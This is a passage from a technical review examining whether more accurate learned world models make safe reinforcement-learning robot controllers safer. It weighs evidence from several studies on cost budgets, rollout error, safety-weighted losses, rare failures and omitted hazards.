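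In a C-shaped maze, a simulated ant trained with ITES reached the goal in 88 percent of trials, with an average cost of 15.2 against a budget of 25. SafeDreamer's cost was 13, but it never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues say that ITES stayed within the budget across seeds, but the table lists its cost as 15.2 ± 17.3 over five seeds. If 17.3 is the standard deviation between seeds, at least one seed must have exceeded the budget, because five costs between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 cannot vary that much.

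Two observations by Gorbov and colleagues suggest that compounding error can make a policy less safe. On a simpler navigation task, a version without subgoals was clearly less safe than ITES. It could check only ten imagined steps, because longer rollouts would have made the world model diverge. Adding up the predicted costs of all the imagined states, instead of checking one at random, also led to worse safety. They attribute this to accumulated prediction errors and exploding gradients, but they did not test the two causes separately.

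They plotted the world model's error on data from random actions, but they did not compare models with different errors or report the error on states visited by the final policy. The gain could have come from subgoals, shorter rollouts or better estimates of the safety cost. Removing the safety terms from the high-level policy raised the cost substantially, so choosing safe subgoals was an important part of the improvement.

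### Experiments that changed the model's training

Latyshev and colleagues come close to the ideal test in one experiment. SPOWL normally learns to predict latent vectors without reconstructing the robot's observations. They added a decoder and a reconstruction loss, and tried three weights for that loss. They also tried a version without the usual loss for predicting the next latent vector. The decoder did not improve safety, and it clearly reduced the reward.

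This shows that a more demanding training objective need not make a robot safer, but the results don't include prediction error, so the decoder may not have improved the predictions. The cost estimates and the policy also use the same latent vectors as the dynamics model, so changing the loss changes their inputs too. In addition, each version collected its own data.

The other close match gives some variables more weight than others. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) keep a one-step loss but multiply the squared error of each state variable by a safety weight. For a variable s_j and constraints of the form h̄_i(s) + b_i ≤ 0, the weight is the product over all constraints of

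|∂h̄_i/∂s_j| / |b_i| + 1.

If a car must stay within 0.5 m of the lane centre, the left and right limits each contribute a factor of 1/0.5 + 1 = 3. These factors multiply, so an error in the car's offset counts nine times as much as an equal error in a variable without a limit.

After training, the method measures rollout errors on 1,000 trajectories and uses them to put a range around every prediction. It then checks whether these ranges stay clear of unsafe states on 2,000 new trajectories. This gives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe. Smaller rollout errors give narrower ranges, which can raise this bound. With the paper's settings, the bound cannot exceed 83 percent, even if all 2,000 trajectories pass.

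The safety weights improved verified safety in an ablation, but Ma, Kantaros and colleagues expected them to raise the unweighted error, because the model gives up some accuracy on less critical variables. This supports the idea that accuracy matters for safety when it is accuracy on the variables most critical to safety. The experiment does not test multi-step training, and the policies again collect new data as they learn.

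Violations can also fall without a better fit. *CAPSULE (2026)* uses a dynamics model in which the effect of an action is linear in the action. This model fitted the data about as well as an ensemble of unrestricted networks, but the full method had substantially fewer violations than the alternatives it was tested against. Its advantage probably comes from how it uses the model to adjust unsafe actions.

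### Rare events and missing hazards

A model with lower average error can still make larger errors in rare, dangerous conditions. Suppose one stretch of road in a thousand is icy. One model's predicted stopping position is off by 0.1 m on dry road and 2 m on ice, while another's is off by 0.15 m everywhere. The first has the lower root-mean-square error, 0.12 m against 0.15 m, but is far more dangerous on ice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence (2026)* warns that, for behaviour too, a high average success rate can conceal rare but severe failures.

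Small tests can miss such failures too. Gorbov and colleagues evaluated each policy over 40 episodes. A policy with no violations in 40 independent episodes could still have a true violation rate as high as 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

Collecting data on dangerous situations improves predictions but involves risk, so a more accurate model can require taking more risk during learning. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), loosening the safety thresholds for data collection from 0.1 to 0.5 let the system try a wider range of controls and lowered the squared error of the safety predictions from 0.70 to 0.37.

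Other failures have nothing to do with the accuracy of the dynamics. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes **cost underestimation** from an **omitted hazard**. With cost underestimation, the planner's rules include the hazard, but the prediction makes it look less serious than it is, as with the braking car. An omitted hazard is missing from the rules. If the car's cost function penalises hitting the barrier but not a cyclist, the car can still choose a plan that hits the cyclist, even if it predicts the cyclist's path perfectly.

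A learned cost function can also miss hazards it is meant to detect. After 30,000 random steps, the ITES cost model identified only 20 to 30 percent of the hazardous states in the maze, and it needed about 500,000 training steps to perform competently. Until then, better state predictions would have had limited value, because the cost model would have classified many correctly predicted hazardous states as safe.

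*SafeDojo (2026)*, which trains robot policies in a learned world model, also depends heavily on cost prediction. Without its cost predictor, the policy completed one test task safely in only 38 percent of trials. The full method's predicted cost was 0.101, below the limit of 0.2, but according to the paper, this does not establish that the robot will meet the constraint in use.

*Towards Safe World Models* proposes looking for **decision-critical errors**, which change a safety-relevant decision such as whether a plan is acceptable. For the braking car, the model's error changes that decision only if braking begins between 25 and 26.7 m from the barrier. A planner that brakes as late as possible will begin braking in that range.
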